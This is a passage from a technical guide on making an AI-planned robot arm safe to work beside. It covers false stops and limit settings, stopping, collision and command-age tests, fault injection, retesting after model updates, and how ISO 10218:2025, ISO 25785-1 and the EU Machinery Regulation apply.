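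Requiring several bad readings in a row reduces false alarms but delays real ones. At 50 readings a second, the example arm would react 80 ms later if it waited for five bad readings instead of one. At full speed, with a person walking towards the arm, this delay adds 21 cm to the separation distance. It is often better to add a warning threshold at which the arm only slows down, so that fewer disturbances reach the stop threshold.

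Frequent stops tempt people to loosen the limits. Standard Bots, for example, lets users with the robot's PIN change how sensitive the arm is to collisions. Suppose the example arm has a force limit of 120 N and carries 2 kg, but its payload setting is zero. When it pulls upwards on a stiff lid with 100 N, the controller adds the load's weight to that force, registers 120 N and stops the arm. Raising the limit to 140 N prevents the false stops, but the arm can then press down on a hand with 160 N. Correcting the payload setting would have prevented them without increasing that force.

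People may also bypass the protection altogether, as Urada did when he climbed the fence. DGUV's *Industrial robots* classes defeating protective measures as foreseeable misuse, so designers have to expect it. The controller should record the cause of every stop. If one limit causes most of the stops, engineers have reason to check for a wrong setting, a badly placed sensor or a planner that repeatedly issues commands that are too fast. Whoever is responsible for the risk assessment should approve any change to a limit.

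## Testing the limits and meeting standards and law

The example arm's limits depend on assumed figures for its braking, collision forces and command delay. Engineers have to measure all three before anyone works beside the arm, then check that the limits hold when something fails. Stopping tests come first, because a longer stop changes both the separation distance and the freshness window.

In most of these tests, a simple program should replace the planner and send the worst commands the controller can receive, such as a move at full speed towards the bench. A real planner rarely sends such commands, so testing with one could let the arm pass without reaching a limit.

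### Stopping time and distance

ISO 10218-1, the part of the industrial robot standard that covers the robot itself, includes a mandatory method for measuring stopping time and distance (ISO, 2025). For the example arm, the tester attaches the full 2 kg load, stretches the arm out and runs it at 1.0 m/s. The tester then triggers the sensor that will watch for people and times the stop from that moment, so the result includes the reaction time. Downward motion is usually the hardest to stop because gravity works against the brakes. Each stop category the arm uses needs its own test.

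The arm passes if it stops within 0.4 s and 25 cm of the trigger on every run. If braking takes 0.36 s instead of the assumed 0.30 s, the separation distance has to increase from 1.20 to 1.33 m. Brakes wear, so the test needs repeating at intervals.

### Collision force and pressure

ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023), a specification for robots in professional use, describes how to measure contact force and pressure. A draft of it (ISO, 2023) treats pinching and crushing separately from impacts. For impacts, the measuring device can move when the robot hits it or stay fixed, in which case the tester converts the reading.

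To imitate a clamped hand, the tester fits the device with a spring as stiff as a hand (75 N/mm), fixes it to the bench and drives the arm into it. The force has to stay below 280 N throughout and below 140 N after the first half second. The device needs calibration, because one that reads 5 per cent low shows about 140 N when the real force is 147 N.

Pressure needs measuring as well as force, because a narrow edge can stay within the force limit and still exceed the pressure limit. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the standards committee, explains that pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, and force limits for large or padded surfaces.

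The number of test points depends on where the arm could touch or trap someone. Six would be a reasonable start for the example arm: the tool above the bench at short, medium and full reach, the elbow, the gripper fingers, and the sharpest object the arm may hold. Short reach is important because forces can be higher near the robot's base, as Kirschner and colleagues found.

Three runs at each point are enough to find the worst ones, but not to show that those points are safe. Suppose the force after half a second averages 120 N at one point, with a standard deviation of 5 N. If the forces follow a normal distribution, a standard statistical method gives a level that, with 95 per cent confidence, at least 95 per cent of collisions stay below:

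| Runs | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 + 7.66 × 5 | 158 N |
| 5 | 120 + 4.20 × 5 | 141 N |
| 10 | 120 + 2.91 × 5 | 135 N |

The same average force meets the 140 N limit after ten runs but not after three or five, because so few runs give a poor estimate of the spread. Three runs at each of the six points and ten more at each of the two worst add up to 38 collisions.

### The distribution of command age

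For every step, the controller should record when the camera took the image, when the command arrived and when it took effect, because an average can hide rare long delays. Suppose 99 of every 100 chunks reach the example arm after the usual 273 ms and one takes 2 s. The first step of the late chunk is about two seconds old, but the average age of first steps rises only from 339 to 356 ms. If the arm requests chunks continuously, a late one arrives roughly every 27 seconds.

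The record should therefore show the whole distribution of delays, including the longest, and cover at least one full shift when the network is busiest. In eight hours the arm receives about 105,000 chunks, enough to show delays that affect one chunk in a thousand. Such delays often come in clusters, so the tester should count the separate stalls as well as the delayed chunks.

The time stamps need a separate check. A row of lights in the camera's view can count milliseconds on the robot's clock, so that each image shows when it was taken. The allowance for clock error should include any lag between that time and the image's time stamp.

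The arm fails this test if the controller executes a step that is too old. Long delays alone do not count as a failure. The number of steps the controller refuses is a separate result that shows whether the arm can work at a useful rate.

### Fault injection

The tester now causes faults on purpose while the example arm moves at 0.25 m/s, with a dummy 1.2 m away in place of a person. The arm relies on the planner's images for the dummy's position. The freshness window is 0.48 s, less 20 ms for clock error, so no step may run more than 0.46 s after its image. The arm then needs up to 0.18 s to stop, so it has to be at rest within 0.64 s of the last image it could use.

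| Fault | Expected response | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The network delays a chunk by 2 s | The arm finishes its valid steps, stops and refuses the late chunk | At rest within 0.64 s of the last usable image; no motion when the chunk arrives |
| A chunk arrives twice | The controller discards the copy | Same path as without the copy |
| Two chunks arrive in the wrong order | The controller keeps the newer one | No step from the older chunk runs after the newer one arrives |
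| A chunk never arrives | The arm finishes its valid steps and stops | At rest within 0.64 s of the last usable image |
| The server's clock is wrong by 5 s | Nothing changes, because the controller uses the robot's clock | The controller accepts the same steps as before |
| The camera software repeats one image with new time stamps | The controller notices that the camera's frame counter has stopped | At rest within 0.64 s of the last real image |
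| The planner crashes during a chunk | The arm finishes its valid steps, stops and keeps hold of its load | At rest within 0.64 s of the last usable image; after a restart, no motion until a chunk based on a new image arrives |
| A crate appears 15 cm ahead of the tool | A separate sensor detects it and the arm stops | No contact |

The crate is 15 cm away because the arm needs 3.4 cm to stop and the position uncertainties add 10 cm.

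An error in the robot's own time stamps is harder to detect than one in the server's clock. If the camera's clock runs 0.2 s ahead of the controller's, every image appears 0.2 s newer than it is. The first step then appears to be 139 ms old, although the network round trip alone takes 250 ms. A controller that also rejects commands younger than the round trip time would detect this error, but not one of 50 ms. The allowance for clock error has to cover any offset the controller cannot detect.

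A separate instrument, such as a high-speed camera, should record whether the arm moved, because a fault in the controller may also make its log wrong.

Tests should introduce faults at random moments, because some faults, like the pauses that D'Agati and colleagues' check missed, cause harm only if they occur during a short interval. Thirty runs without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent, while 300 runs without a failure show that it is below about 1 per cent. At 30 seconds a run, 300 runs take two and a half hours per fault, so a program should run them overnight.

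### What tests can show about the planner

Trials with the real planner show how often it completes tasks, how often it runs into the limits and which mistakes are common, but not whether dangerous mistakes are rare enough. Even after 1,000 trials without a dangerous command, an arm that performs 60 tasks an hour could still receive one every five or six hours.

Certification has to be based on tests of the layer that enforces the limits. If the arm stays within its speed limit when a test program sends the worst possible commands, it will also stay within it with any planner that uses the same connection. For hazards that no limit covers, such as boiling water in an open cup, trials of the planner are the only evidence, however weak.

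### Retesting after a model update

A new version of the planner does not change the arm's brakes or the stiffness of a hand. If the limits also stay the same, engineers can keep some results:

| Test | Repeat after a model update? |
|---|---|
| Stopping time and distance | No, if the loads stay within the tested range |
| Collision force and pressure | Only if the planner may pick up new objects or work in new places |
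| Command age | Yes |
| Fault injection | Yes, because the new software may handle time stamps or chunks differently |
| Task trials | Yes, especially for hazards the limits do not cover |

Suppose the new model is larger and takes 150 ms longer to answer. The first step is then 489 ms old when it takes effect, so the controller refuses every chunk and the arm never moves. This is safe, but it gives someone a reason to lengthen the window to 0.6 s, which would change a limit and require a new hazard calculation.

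The update may also make the planner reach the limits more often, causing more stops and more brake wear. Detecting a small change takes many trials. If the old model triggers a stop in 2 per cent of tasks and the new one in 4 per cent, engineers need about 1,100 trials of each model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

EU law also distinguishes updates by their effect on safety. The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also create a need for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the machine's safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A planner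 update that leaves the limits unchanged will often not meet this last condition, but it might if the new model starts to pick up knives and the arm needs a guard connected to its safety system.

Manufacturers should cover the software updates they foresee in their risk assessments. Whoever makes a substantial modification does not have to repeat tests on parts of an assembly that the change does not affect. To skip those tests, engineers need proof that the limits are the same, such as a comparison of the safety settings before and after the update.

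### ISO 10218:2025

In the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, part 1 is for robot manufacturers and part 2 is for the companies that install robots in a workplace. Both parts apply to the example arm, because its speed limit is set for the robot itself, while the separation distance and contact limits depend on the bench, the tool and the people nearby.

The new edition divides robots into two classes. According to IBF Solutions, Class I is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and their safety functions usually need only Performance Level b, which allows more frequent failures than level d. ISO 10218-1 includes a test of the maximum force such a robot can exert. Class II covers all other industrial robots. It would include the example arm, because the arm has 26 kg of moving parts and can exceed the force limit for a hand.

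The previous edition generally required level d with a two-channel structure for every safety function. The new edition gives each function a default level, such as c for the emergency stop and d for a protective stop or a reduced-speed limit. Designers can choose a different level if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment.

Most of ISO/TS 15066, including the contact limits, is now in ISO 10218-2. The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only a complete application can be safe for people to work alongside. An arm sold as safe for contact still needs collision tests with its actual tool and task.

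Part 1 also has new cybersecurity requirements, but only where security affects the robot's safety. If an arm receives its commands from a remote server, those requirements cover the risk of someone taking over the server.

ISO 10218 (ISO, 2025) excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can reach, and the hazards created by a mobile platform's movement when it carries an arm. The standard therefore covers the example arm in a workshop but not in a home kitchen.

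Standards are voluntary, but following them can make it easier to show compliance with the law. In the EU, a product that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The two parts of ISO 10218 gained that status on 7 September 2026, under the old Machinery Directive. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes plans to adopt the new edition as a national standard in the United States and Canada, as both countries did with the previous one.

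### ISO 25785-1 for robots that balance

Humanoids and other robots that fall over when they lose power have no safety standard of their own yet. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO lists it as a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment on the text. It will cover two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that balance actively, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A second part will cover how companies install and use these robots.

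In ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3 gives May 2028 as the target for publishing the standard, which more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on. She calls the three-year schedule fast for a standard. Until publication, humanoid manufacturers will have to justify their safe states case by case.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that a correction moved the date from 14 January. Unlike ISO 10218, the regulation also covers consumer machines. It exempts machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories, which probably includes some experimental robots with AI planners.

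Several provisions concern "self-evolving behaviour". A control system that has such behaviour and can operate with varying autonomy must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on its safety decisions and keep the data for a year.

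Position limits in the controller can define the movement space directly. The task is harder to define for a planner that accepts any spoken instruction. For the example arm, the manufacturer might specify the task as moving objects of up to 2 kg between trays on one bench, but the controller cannot use joint positions to distinguish a cup from a knife.

The strictest rule requires an independent body to assess safety functions that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. In the example arm, a scanner and a conventional speed limiter can protect people without the planner, so the rule would not apply to the planner. It could apply to a learned person detector that lets the arm speed up when nobody is near.

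The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Its introduction says that the rule on independent assessment should not cover software that cannot learn and only executes programmed functions. A model that keeps learning during use is clearly not in that category, but most models stop changing after training. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the regulation applies based on what a system can do, not only on when it learns, so a fixed model might also count as self-evolving. Intertek could gain business from this broad reading. However, a narrow reading would exempt most learned detectors from independent assessment, even though they can miss people whether or not they are still learning.

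Manufacturers have complained about this uncertainty. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four industry associations asked to delay the AI provisions by at least 24 months. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that independent assessment is crucial for such machines. By March 2026 the associations had dropped the request without giving a reason, but they still wanted more time for the cybersecurity rules.

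The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, exempts machinery from most direct obligations under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It instructs the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that their effect depends on what the Commission writes.

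The new requirements will cover AI systems that count as safety components, which excludes AI used only for automation or convenience unless its failure would endanger someone. A manufacturer could argue that the example arm's planner is not a safety component because the controller keeps its mistakes within safe limits. The argument is weaker if the arm handles knives or boiling water, where a wrong command can injure someone even at a permitted speed.

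### Is there a legal limit on command age?

None of these rules appears to set a maximum age for commands from an AI planner. The Machinery Regulation's requirements for control systems and network failures set no such limit. ISO 10218-1 has clauses on limiting speed, stopping time and stopping distance, and one on communications, but its table of contents lists none on command age. The published scope of ISO 25785-1 does not mention command age either, although that draft can still change.

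The Machinery Regulation's general duties cover old commands. A network connection that drops, returns or fluctuates must not create a hazardous situation. That includes a two-second stall and the burst of old commands that may follow. A fault in the control system's hardware or logic must not create one either, which would include a frozen camera if the arm relies on it to avoid people.

The manufacturer also has to set the limits of every safety function as part of its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change those limits if doing so could be dangerous. If a freshness window protects people, the manufacturer therefore has to base it on the hazard rather than simply copy a software default.
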